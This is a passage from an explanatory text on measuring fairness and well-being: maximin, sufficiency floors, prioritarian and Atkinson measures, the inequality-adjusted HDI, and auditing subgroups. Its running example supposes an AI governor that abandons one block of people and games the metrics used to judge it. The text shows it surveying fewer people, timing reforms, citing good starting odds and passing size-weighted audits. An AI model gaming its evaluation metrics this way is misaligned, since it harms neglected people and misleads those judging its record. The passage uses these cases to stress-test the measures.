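Rawls raised the most familiar objection to his own principle. It seems extraordinary, he wrote, that whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also gave a mathematical version, in which one option pays 0 or n, the other pays 1/n or 1, and the chooser doesn't know the odds. Maximin always favours the second option because its worst payoff, 1/n, is more than 0. When n is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to guarantee at least a millionth.

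He answered that such choices don't arise in a society that satisfies his other principles. In such a society, fair opportunities keep increasing the number of educated people, which holds down the highest incomes. The better-off gain only in ways that also help the poorest, for instance because high pay covers the cost of training.

Arrow thought this was clearly false, because a government can cut income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He also saw that if everyone's satisfaction always rose together, maximin and the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. His counterexample to maximin was a medical procedure that keeps people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but costs so much that it reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require a society to pay for it.

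Health services face milder versions of that choice every year, so the objection is strong against maximin as a complete guide to spending. It is much weaker against using maximin to flag outcomes that need explaining. In the running example, the worst-off lose 90 points each, and an observer can ask why without committing to spend the whole national income on them.

Concern for the worst-off can also go wrong when the measure leaves out part of what matters to them. Chung models an economy in which people differ in productive ability and respond to incentives. When the differences are large enough, everyone, including the least advantaged, has higher well-being under utilitarianism than under Rawls's two principles. This can happen because the difference principle maximises the primary goods of the least advantaged, and having more of these goods does not always mean higher well-being. A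 principle that directly maximised the lowest level of well-being, with the same policies available, could not leave the least advantaged worse off than utilitarianism does.

### Which period to judge

Suppose a governor has two plans for Dana and Eli, whose well-being in each year can simply be added up.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: Dana | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan A: Eli | 2 | 6 | 8 |
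| Plan B: Dana | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan B: Eli | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Maximin applied year by year picks Plan B, because the lowest level each year is 3 under Plan B and 2 under Plan A. But over the two years Plan B is worse for both Dana and Eli, who would each get 6 in total instead of 8.

A governor that reports annual minimums has the same incentive. It would avoid any reform that gives someone a bad first year, such as retraining that costs a worker a year's wages, even if that person came out ahead. Measuring over a longer period solves this, but only if people can survive the bad year. If 2 is too little to live on, Eli dies before the second year and never reaches the total of 8. The observer could therefore add up good and bad years, but check separately that nobody falls below subsistence in any of them.

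### When one person sets the minimum

Unlike an average, a minimum over individuals depends on one person, who may be someone no government could help much. Arrow described an individual who, for physical or psychological reasons, gets little pleasure from anything. Such a person could determine all distribution policy while hardly benefiting from it.

Counting primary goods avoids this difficulty, because two people with the same rights and income rank as equally well off, whatever they feel. But it can hide need. Arrow's example was a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 of treatment a year, at 1973 prices, to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. On an index of income, he ranks no lower than a healthy person with the same salary. Adding health to the index would reveal the difference, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh health against income.

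Measurement error is a further problem. Suppose everybody's true level is 100, and a survey's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 1,000 answers will be very close to 100, but the lowest answer will typically be about 68. In a survey of 100,000 people, the lowest will be about 56. More data therefore makes the average more accurate but the recorded minimum less accurate. A governor judged on that minimum could improve its record by surveying fewer people, and a single data-entry error, such as 10 typed for 100, could ruin it.

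### Groups, percentages and floors

One common fix is to look for the worst-off group instead of the worst-off person. Errors then largely cancel out within each group. But a small group can still look worst by chance, and the method can miss the worst-off individuals, as well as critics scattered across the country.

Another is to average the lowest few per cent, whoever they are. With the same survey errors and everyone truly at 100, the lowest one per cent would average about 73 in any large sample. That is still too low, but it doesn't sink as the survey grows, so a change from one year to the next means something. This method also finds scattered people, provided the percentage is small. In the running example, the result depends on where the analyst draws the line:

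| Share of the population averaged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Lowest 5% | 100 | 83.6 |
| Lowest 10% | 100 | 92.8 |
| Lowest 40% | 100 | 99.7 |
| Lowest 50% | 100 | 100.2 |

Averaging over the poorest 40 per cent nearly hides the disaster, although it sounds like a way to show concern for the poor. If the average covers the poorest half instead, it rises.

The remaining repair is a *floor*, a level below which nobody may fall. Harry Frankfurt defended a related idea, which philosophers call *sufficientarianism*, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more than others. Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) later separated this into two claims, that lifting people above the threshold of having enough is especially important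 and that inequality above it does not matter. The first is plausible, but the second is far less so, since it would let a government give every new benefit to the rich once the poor had just enough.

A guaranteed floor avoids much of the trouble with judging a country by its worst-off person. If the floor consists of things a government can provide, such as food, basic treatment, schooling and a fair hearing, a person with an incurable illness can still have all of them. Officials can also check each case recorded below the floor, so a typing error gets corrected instead of deciding the verdict on the whole country. The floor is comparatively easy to define for rights, because whether a court heard a prisoner's case is a yes-or-no question.

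Somebody still has to set the level of the floor, and the choice can change the verdict. The governor in the running example fails with a floor of 50 and passes with a floor of 8. If the floor takes absolute priority, the problem of the billion and the penny recurs at the threshold, because the last penny needed to reach it outweighs any gain above it. If the government reports only how many people are below the floor, it has an incentive to help those nearest the line, as with the headcount ratio. A floor works best as a guarantee with a target of zero failures and a record of how far below it each person has fallen.

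Rawls's own reasoning arguably supports a floor as much as the difference principle. If people behind the veil of ignorance care little about gains above a satisfactory level, they need a guarantee of that level, but it is less clear why they should insist on raising the minimum as high as possible. A Rawlsian can answer that people who receive only the bare essentials may withdraw from a society whose gains go to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls later added a floor, ranked above the liberties, which requires a society to meet basic needs at least far enough for people to understand and use their rights.

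### What people choose

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people in something like the original position would agree unanimously on a principle, and whether they would choose the difference principle. Groups of five students studied four ways to distribute income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average subject to a floor, or maximize the average subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom. After discussion, they had to decide unanimously, and those who wanted a floor had to agree on its amount. Chance then assigned each student a place in the income distribution, which determined their pay.

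Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, combined results from the United States and Canada with those of a replication in Poland. Of 81 groups, about 78 per cent chose the average with a floor, 12 per cent the plain average and 9 per cent the limit on the gap. One group chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. Most groups therefore chose a principle between the ones Rawls and Harsanyi had predicted impartial people would choose.

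Maximin was also unpopular in most later experiments. Teng, Wang and Yang survey them in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* and report that 13.7 per cent of participants followed the difference principle in one study behind a veil of ignorance and 9 per cent in another. But a student in such an experiment risks losing only a few dollars, whereas Rawls was concerned with people losing the means to a decent life.

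Teng and colleagues tried to reproduce that loss in the laboratory. Participants chose how to divide money between two people without knowing which of them they would be. The options ran from 240 units for one and nothing for the other to 80 each, so greater equality meant a smaller total. Afterwards they earned more money by moving sliders to an exact position, but only those who had received at least 75 units could see a numerical scale, which made the task much easier. Most participants now chose the equal split, the only efficient division that gave both people the scale. More than a third still chose it when lacking the scale was less of a disadvantage.

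This result supports maximin less strongly than it first appears to. The experimenters calculated that anyone who could complete three more sliders with the scale than without it would also maximise expected earnings by choosing the equal split. When falling below a threshold causes that large a loss, even a person who cares only about the average has a reason to protect the worst-off.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked 2,508 participants across five studies to choose a principle for an AI system. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer-controlled players, and some had denser fields than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help where it would add most to the group's harvest or help the worst-off players. People who did not know which field they would get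 were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who knew. Those who did not know also gave fairness as a reason more often, and were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference.

But the participants had only those two principles to choose from, so we can't tell from the studies whether people would want an AI system to put the worst-off first without limit. They might prefer a guaranteed minimum with the average maximised above it, which is what most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

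## Giving extra weight to the worse-off: prioritarian measures

*Prioritarianism* falls between averaging, which counts a gain in well-being the same whoever receives it, and maximin, which counts only gains to the worst-off. It gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A gain to better-off people can therefore outweigh a loss to the worst-off, but only if the gain is sufficiently larger than the loss.

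### The priority view

Economists had used the prioritarian idea since about 1970, but philosophers took it up widely only after Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, as Adler and Norheim recount in *Introduction* (2022), the opening chapter of a book on prioritarian policy. Parfit borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a serious medical condition. It can move to a city, where the ill child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit set the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. A prioritarian may still choose the city, if one point for a child at 9 matters more than five points for a child at 20.

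An egalitarian might also choose the city, but to narrow the gap between the children. Parfit's prioritarian cares only how badly off each child is, and would give the ill child's gain the same weight if the other child didn't exist. Parfit compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in levelling down.

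In symbols, a prioritarian ranks outcomes by

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where wᵢ is person i's well-being level and g is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly. The square root is an example. Raising someone from 9 to 16 adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 3 to 4, and raising someone from 100 to 121 also adds 1. Seven points for the poorer person count as much as twenty-one for the richer one. (This discount applies to well-being itself, on top of the smaller benefit that a rich person gets from an extra euro.)

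Moving a point of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks, therefore always improves the outcome. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle, and Adler and Norheim's *Theory of Prioritarianism* (2022) identifies it as what separates prioritarians from utilitarians, who are indifferent to such a transfer. The formula also lets an analyst comparing two policies leave out anyone whose well-being is the same under both, because that person adds the same amount to each total.

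### The Atkinson family

Many functions rise ever more slowly, and they give very different amounts of priority. The most widely used family comes from a 1970 article on income inequality by the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

The parameter γ (zero or more) sets how much priority the worse-off get. A point of well-being for someone at level a counts (b/a)^γ times as much as a point for someone at level b. With γ = 0, every point counts the same, and W is the sum of well-being. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. In Nagel's example, the city ranks higher only if γ is above about 1.9.

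The totals are hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted them into an *equally distributed equivalent*, the level which, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual unequal distribution. To find it, an analyst averages g over the population and then reverses g:

EDE = ((1/n) × Σ wᵢ^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

When γ is 1, this becomes the geometric mean. When γ is 2, it is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. In the running example, 99 blocks are at 102 and one is at 10, so the average reciprocal is 0.99/102 + 0.01/10 = 0.010706, and the result is 1/0.010706 = 93.41. Everyone was at 100 before the AI governor took over, so a result below 100 means the governor has made things worse by this measure.

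| γ | Weight of a point at level 10 relative to one at 102 | Equally distributed equivalent after | Gain to each of the other 99 blocks that would offset the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101.08 | 0.91% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 100.60 | 1.39% |
| 1 | 10.2 | 99.66 | 2.35% |
| 2 | 104 | 93.41 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,061 | 71.58 | no finite gain |

The other blocks actually gained 2 per cent, so the governor passes only if γ is below about 0.86. Mild priority isn't enough to protect the last block. Even with γ at 0.5, which gives its members more than three times the weight of anyone else, the gains to the other 99 blocks outweigh their loss.

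The last column changes abruptly between γ = 2 and γ = 3. The other blocks would have to gain 28 per cent at 2.5 and 129 per cent at 2.9, and at 3 no gain is enough. This is because, when γ is above 1, g has a ceiling that it never reaches, however well a person's life goes. At γ = 3, g(w) is −1/(2w²), which is always below zero. A block at 100 scores −0.00005, so any gain it makes must add less than 0.00005 to the total, and gains by 99 such blocks must add less than 0.00495. The last block's fall from 100 to 10 subtracts exactly 0.00495.

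A γ of 3 would not protect a smaller group, though. Suppose that only 1,000 people, rather than 100,000, fall from 100 to 10 in a country of ten million. With γ at 3, a gain of 0.5 per cent for everyone else would make up for their loss. γ would have to be at least 5 before no gain to everyone else, however large, could do so, and 8 if there were a single victim. Prioritarian measures add up gains across people, just as averages do, so the dilution rule still applies to them in a weaker form.

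A prioritarian could reply that health services have to accept such bargains. That is a good answer when the loss comes from a shortage of money, but a poor one when the governor has jailed a thousand critics. The formula, like the Gini coefficient, gives both cases the same score if the levels are the same. Adler and Norheim acknowledge that measures of this kind also can't distinguish bad luck from the results of people's own choices.

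### Where the parameter comes from

Parfit gave no value for the strength of priority. Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, quote his advice that "we must simply use our judgement". Researchers have tried to estimate a value by asking the public and studying what governments do.

Some surveys use a "leaky bucket" question, which asks how much money a transfer from rich to poor could lose before it stopped being worthwhile. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn put this question to students in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality* (1999), and the answers implied parameters well below 0.5. Questions about health produce much higher values. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2017), Robson and colleagues asked 246 members of the English public to weigh total health against its distribution, and reported a median of 10.95.

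A parameter near 11 is less extreme than it sounds when people's levels are close together, as they are for lifetime health. If one group can expect 20 per cent more healthy years than another, a parameter of 11 gives an extra year about seven times as much weight in the less healthy group. But in the running example, the same parameter would give a point at level 10 about a hundred billion times as much weight as a point at level 102, so a value estimated for one good over one range may be useless for another.

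The public may also not be prioritarian. Adler and Norheim report that a review of surveys and experiments found no broad support for the Pigou-Dalton principle. They don't think this refutes prioritarianism, since a moral theory can be right and unpopular. But the finding makes it harder to present a survey median as the will of the people.

Governments' choices are another source of weights. In "inverse optimum" studies, economists work backwards from a country's tax rates to the weights that would make those rates optimal. Official guidance on appraising policy sometimes states a number. The UK Treasury has used 1.3 for income, which makes a pound worth about two and a half times as much to someone with half the income. US guidance issued in 2023 used 1.4, until the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. But these numbers mainly measure how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to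 a person as their income rises, so a utilitarian could accept them without giving the worse-off any priority.

Statistical offices often avoid choosing a single parameter value by publishing results for several. The US Census Bureau reports Atkinson's measure of household income inequality at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The country in the running example would count as having made progress at all three values.

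Nebel and Stefánsson doubt that any value will fit people's judgements about both small and large changes. Suppose that two people are equally well off, and an official refuses to make one of them 0.9 per cent worse off so that the other can be 1 per cent better off. The refusal seems reasonable. Yet if the official's judgements depend only on ratios of well-being, as they do in the Atkinson family, the official must also refuse to make half of a population 8 per cent worse off, *however much* the other half would gain. (The refusal corresponds to a parameter just above 11, close to the English median.)

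Prioritarians can answer that people have poor intuitions about percentages of well-being, or that the moral value of well-being does have a ceiling. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that those who distrust such intuitions have no other way to choose a parameter. They also find it hard to believe that such a small loss could outweigh any gain, however large. This seems a serious problem for prioritarianism as a complete theory. As with maximin, the problem matters less if the measure only flags outcomes that need explaining, but whoever uses it should publish the verdict for a range of parameters and show where it changes.

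### The Atkinson index and the Human Development Index

Because an unequal distribution has an equally distributed equivalent below its average whenever γ is above 0, the shortfall can serve as a measure of inequality. With μ as the average, the *Atkinson index* is

A = 1 − EDE/μ

In the running example, A is 0 when γ is 0, 0.014 when γ is 1, 0.076 when γ is 2 and 0.29 when γ is 3. A value of 0.076 means the country could give up 7.6 per cent of its total well-being and be no worse by this standard, if everyone shared the rest equally. Rearranging the formula gives EDE = μ × (1 − A), which is the average reduced to account for inequality.

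The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses this markdown in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. UNDP scores each country from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, education and income, and the ordinary Human Development Index (HDI) is the geometric mean of the three scores. For the adjusted version, UNDP multiplies each score by 1 − A before taking the mean, where A is the Atkinson index for that dimension with γ set to 1.

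Iceland ranks first in UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025). Adjusting for inequality lowers its life expectancy score by 2.0 per cent, its education score by 2.3 per cent and its income score by 10.7 per cent. The adjusted scores are 0.945, 0.942 and 0.882, and their geometric mean is 0.923, compared with an unadjusted HDI of 0.972. Unequal countries lose far more. In the report of December 2026, the adjustment lowers Brazil's HDI from 0.798 to 0.642, according to Passos (2026), in *Brasil chega ao 83º lugar no IDH, mas desigualdade freia avanço*. Grandi (2026), in *Brasil avança no IDH mundial, mas desigualdade ainda preocupa*, puts the loss at almost 20 per cent.

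The adjusted index would fall only slightly in the running example. If all three dimensions changed in the same proportions as well-being does there, a country's adjusted index would fall from 0.800 to 0.797. By comparison, the global HDI rose by about 0.005 a year before 2020, and by only 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). An ordinary year of progress for the other 99 blocks could therefore hide the fall.

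Another weakness is that UNDP measures inequality in each dimension separately, partly because the data come from different sources. Two countries could each have 100 blocks. In the first, one block scores 0.1 in health, another scores 0.1 in education and a third scores 0.1 in income. In the second, a single block scores 0.1 in all three. All other scores are 0.8. Both countries get an adjusted index of 0.784, because each dimension has 99 blocks at 0.8 and one at 0.1. But the worst-off blocks have a combined score of 0.4 (the geometric mean of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1) in the first country and 0.1 in the second.

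To tell these countries apart, an analyst would need both linked records, which show each person's score in all three dimensions, and a γ above 1. With γ at 1, the result is a geometric mean of geometric means, which comes to 0.784 however the low scores are spread over people. With γ at 2, the linked records give 0.777 for the country with three partly deprived blocks and 0.748 for the one where a single block is deprived in all three dimensions.

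A single zero also reduces a geometric mean to zero, so the statisticians who compile the index add a year to everybody's schooling and replace zero incomes with small positive ones. This is sensible if most of the zeros are errors, but it also means that the index treats people recorded as having no schooling or income as if they had some.

### Risks to one person and risks to several

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that prioritarians neglect the *separateness of persons*. A chance of a gain can compensate someone for a risk of a loss when both fall to the same person. It doesn't compensate that person when the gain would go to somebody else. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of one of Adler's books, makes the point with two people and a risk that is as likely to turn out well as badly. He leaves the size of the possible loss open, and on a scale of 100 it could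 be 18 points:

| | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | Arthur 80, Bob 80 | Arthur 80, Bob 80 |
| Arthur's gamble | Arthur 100, Bob 80 | Arthur 62, Bob 80 |
| Divided gamble | Arthur 80, Bob 100 | Arthur 62, Bob 80 |

Arthur's gamble affects only Arthur and raises his expected level from 80 to 81. If it goes badly, the official who chose it can tell him that it was the best bet for him. Nobody can tell Arthur that about the divided gamble, in which he could only lose and Bob could only gain. Yet both gambles lead to either one person at 100 and the other at 80, or one at 62 and the other at 80. A prioritarian who scores outcomes must therefore treat the gambles alike, and with γ at 1 would reject both.

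In one reply, the philosopher Andrew Williams proposes giving priority to the worse-off only when people's interests conflict, and maximising expected well-being when a choice affects a single person. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases but makes the theory less unified.

Adler defends scoring outcomes by appealing to what an official would choose with full information. Suppose a coin toss will give either Arthur or Bob 100 and the other 61, and the alternative is 80 for both. Beforehand, each would prefer the toss, since it offers an average of 80.5. But an official who sets γ at 1 knows that the result will score worse than 80 for both, whichever way the coin lands. Adler thinks the official should choose now what they would choose with full information, which is 80 for both. Voorhoeve accepts that this is plausible, but points out that it doesn't help with Arthur's gamble, because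 an official who knew that the gamble would go well would take it.

Adler and Norheim explain the general conflict behind these cases: no prioritarian rule can always follow people's unanimous preferences about risks and also always avoid policies that turn out worse whatever happens. Utilitarian rules can do both. Prioritarians can follow unanimous preferences by applying g to people's expected levels, before the risks resolve. Or they can apply g to final levels, as Adler does, and accept that they won't always follow those preferences.

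The choice matters a lot in the running example. Suppose the governor had picked the abandoned block by lottery. Beforehand, everyone would have had a 99 per cent chance of 102 and a 1 per cent chance of 10, which gives an expected level of 101.08. A prioritarian who applied g to those expected levels would approve of the governor at every value of γ, because everyone's prospects had improved. A governor could then excuse almost any disaster that befell a few people by showing that they had started with good odds. Final levels are a better basis for judging a governor's record, and they are what outcome statistics measure. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection also has less force once the risks have resolved and Arthur is at 62.

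For policies with uncertain outcomes, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed finding the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and then averaging those equivalents. This can give a different answer from averaging g. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, compares two policies for three people, with a two-thirds chance of a good state and a one-third chance of a bad one. The first policy gives them 4, 6 and 5 in the good state and 2 each in the bad state. The second gives them 3, 8 and 10 in the good state and 1 each in the bad state. With γ at 1, the second policy has the higher expected equivalent (4.48 against 3.95), but the first has the higher expected average of the logarithms (1.29 against 1.22).

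Zambrano prefers the equivalents because averaging logarithms makes the evaluator cautious about risk as well as inequality, even when only one person is involved. Fleurbaey's method follows people's preferences when everyone is sure to end up equal. With γ at 1, it would still narrowly reject Arthur's gamble, because Bob stays at 80 and the outcomes are unequal.

### Priority by rank

Buchak's *Relative Priority* also gives extra weight to the worse-off, but bases it on their rank instead of their level. In one example, Bob is at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300. The bottom third of the population gets a weight of 5/9, the middle third 3/9 and the top third 1/9, so the society scores 156. It would score 200 if all three were at 200. Buchak compares a society to a chain, whose strength depends more on its weak links than on its strong ones, although no link becomes weaker because another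 is strong. She argues that how well a society is doing likewise depends more on how its worse-off members are doing, and that inequality needn't be bad in itself.

Buchak first argues against Parfit's version by imagining a world that contains only Ann. Raising Ann's well-being from 100 to 200 is, by definition, as good for her as raising it from 200 to 300. A stranger who cares only about Ann should therefore have equally strong reasons to help with either, but Parfit's view makes the reasons for the first stronger. Rank weights avoid this problem because a person alone in the world has all the weight. Buchak also argues that it is hard to tell whether a gain to a rich person counts for less because it benefits that person less or because it matters less morally. Finally, she objects that the view needs a meaningful zero of well-being, which nobody knows how to find.

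The Atkinson family of measures needs a meaningful zero because it works with ratios. A second prioritarian family, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, works with differences between levels and does not need one, though its results depend on the size of the unit.

Rank weights also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the rule that sets them, and that choice can decide whether the governor passes. Buchak's example squares population shares, so the top two-thirds have an importance of 4/9 and the top third 1/9. In the running example, squaring gives the top 99 per cent an importance of 0.9801. The score is 10 + 0.9801 × 92 = 100.17, and the governor passes. Cubing the shares gives 99.27, and the governor fails. Nebel and Stefánsson also argue that rank-weighted formulas face even more severe calibration problems than Parfit's view does.

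Rank weights also mean that evaluators can't ignore people unaffected by a choice. Whether it is better to help Ann or Bob can depend on how well off Cecil is, because his level affects their ranks. An official choosing between clinics in two valleys would need to know how well off the people in both were compared with everyone else in the country.

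## Finding the harmed group by breaking figures down

*Disaggregation* means reporting an indicator separately for each group instead of once for everyone. Suppose the abandoned block in the running example lives in one valley and the statistical office publishes well-being by district. Anyone can then see that one district scores 10 and the other ninety-nine score 102, without choosing a weight or a parameter.

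Whether a breakdown reveals the harmed group depends a lot on where the boundaries are, as with Flint's ZIP codes. If four districts each contain a quarter of the valley, all four average 79, which looks like ordinary hardship over a wide area.

### Too many groups, too few people

Before an office can publish separate figures, someone has to name the groups, record who belongs to each, and find enough members of each to measure. For example, if an office never asks about disability, it can't report separate figures for disabled people, however large its survey.

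Breaking figures down by one trait at a time may miss harm to people with a combination of traits, such as disabled tenants who speak a minority language. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, so a survey of 10,000 people has fewer than ten in each on average. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, before including age.

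Small samples cause false alarms as well as gaps. Suppose a governor refuses 10 per cent of benefit claims regardless of who applies, and an analyst has ten claims from each of the 1,024 groups. By chance alone, about 357 groups will have no refusals and about 72 will have three or more. If the governor refused one group three times as often as the rest, that group would probably be hard to tell apart from those 72. A group with six or more refusals would deserve attention, because chance alone would produce any such group in only about one survey in seven.

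### How many people to check

An observer often only wants to know whether a serious harm is happening at all. If the harm affects a share *p* of the population, a random sample of *n* people has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including no victims. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If a random sample of 1,000 people includes no victims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

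The same formula gives the number of people an observer must check to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one victim. That number is about 300 if the harm strikes 1 in 100, as in the running example, and about 30,000 if it strikes 1 in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 victims in a country of ten million. A single case may be an accident or a clerical error, so it helps to have several to compare. At the rate of 1 in 10,000, the observer would have to check about 91,500 people for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least five victims.

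Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The exact formula is better for very small groups. If a survey reached ten members of a group and none was harmed, the group's true rate of harm could still be 26 per cent.

All of this assumes that the observer would recognise a victim. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of "no serious adverse effects" how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A survey about income and health could include a hundred people under travel bans without recording any of the bans.

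The arithmetic also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be chosen, which is false for people outside every sampling frame. *Missing data as data* points out that a city can be more confident it has no burglaries if 99 per cent of residents report none than if only 10 per cent do. That is reasonable for burglary, which might happen to anyone, but in the running example the 1 per cent who don't respond could be exactly the people at 10.

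### Why small groups come first and last

An analyst who ranks groups from best to worst will usually find small ones at both ends, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre published this rule in 1730. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* is named after it because ignorance of the rule has done so much harm.

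If a disease killed an average of 5 in every 100,000 people a year everywhere, a county of a million people would average 500 deaths over ten years, and its rate would almost certainly be within 10 per cent of the national one. A county of 1,000 would average half a death. It would probably have none, and so share the lowest rate in the country, but one death would put it at twice the national rate and two deaths at four times. *The Law of Small Numbers* describes this pattern in kidney cancer across the 3,141 counties of the United States, where both the highest and the lowest rates are mostly in sparsely populated rural counties.

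A governor could use this pattern as an excuse, since any small group with terrible figures might just be unlucky. Statisticians have a standard correction, called *pooling* or shrinkage, which moves each group's figure towards the overall average, and moves small groups furthest:

pooled estimate = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people sampled from the group, σ is the standard deviation of levels within groups, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. If σ is 20 and τ is 4, then σ²/τ² is 25, and a group with ten people sampled gets w = 2/7. If those ten average 110 by luck in a country that averages 101, the pooled estimate is 103.6, which is more believable.

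But a survey of 1,000 people in the running example would also include about ten from the abandoned block. Their average is 10, and pooling would raise it to 75, so the published table would make a ruined group look only somewhat badly off. The correction fails here because it assumes that true group averages lie within a few points of each other, which is false of a group the governor has abandoned. The raw figure is about fourteen standard errors below the national average, too far to be explained by chance. An analyst who pools should therefore also publish the raw figures and investigate any group whose average is too extreme to be due to chance.

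Another common practice is to leave small groups out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for checking how well a model performs on different groups, lets users set a minimum group size. The minimum prevents false alarms, but the check then misses any harm to smaller groups.

### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combination

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking one trait at a time can completely miss a harmed group. In its example, a population is half black and half white, and half of each race are women. A system approves every black man and white woman and rejects everyone else, so the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

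| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then black people with white people, can find perfect equality both times even if the system treats some combinations of sex and race unfairly. Real systems produce milder forms of this problem without anyone intending it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study by Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making a system fair often worked for single traits but left substantial unfairness toward people with particular combinations of traits.

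The obvious remedy is to check every combination, but an auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people. Any system that makes mistakes treats one set badly by definition, namely the people it was wrong about. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to groups that a rule can define from recorded traits, and weight each gap by the group's size. A system passes if, for every such group,

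(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor sets.

They proved that finding a group that violates this condition is essentially the same task as learning to predict the system's decisions from people's traits. If the system refuses disabled tenants unusually often, knowing that a tenant is disabled helps predict a refusal. And a rule that predicts refusals well picks out a group that the system treats differently. Learning theorists had already shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always solve this prediction problem, even for groups defined by a simple list of traits, so no efficient method can always find the mistreated group either.

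Finding a harmed group can be computationally hard in the worst case, but it is often feasible in practice. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no traits in an instant, though sixty traits would make more than a billion billion. Auditors can also search for harmed groups with ordinary prediction methods such as logistic regression, which tend to work on real data even where theory offers no guarantee. Kearns and colleagues did this on a dataset about crime in US communities with 18 protected traits. They set up a game in which one algorithm trains the system while another looks for the group it treats worst. The resulting systems were approximately fair to a very large class of groups and still reasonably accurate.

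For an AI governor, the weighting by size is a bigger worry than the computing time. Suppose the governor refuses every claim from the abandoned block and approves everyone else's. The block is 1 per cent of the population and its approval rate is 99 percentage points below the overall rate, so the weighted gap is 0.0099. With γ at 0.01, the governor passes, because the dilution rule applies even in this test designed to protect subgroups.

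Himmelreich and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that the weighting discourages collecting data. If a system judges 85 per cent of people correctly overall but only 15 per cent of a small group, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1 per cent of the data and 0.014 when it makes up 2 per cent. An agency could therefore fail the test because it surveyed more of the people it serves badly. Kearns and colleagues have a good reason for the weights, since nobody can estimate a tiny group's approval rate accurately from a general sample, but a pass then shows only that no large group was treated very differently.

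Himmelreich and colleagues propose checking instead whether the system performs well enough for each group, and stating who bears the burden of proof. Suppose "well enough" means being right about at least 70 per cent of a group, and the auditor has ten cases from that group. An auditor who presumes that the system is adequate until the data show otherwise will pass it even if it is right about only five of the ten, while one who presumes that it is inadequate will fail it even if it is right about eight. The stricter presumption seems better suited to a governor, which can usually collect more data to show that it is adequate. Its drawback is that some groups are too small for the governor to prove that it serves them well, even if it serves every member well.

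### Multicalibration

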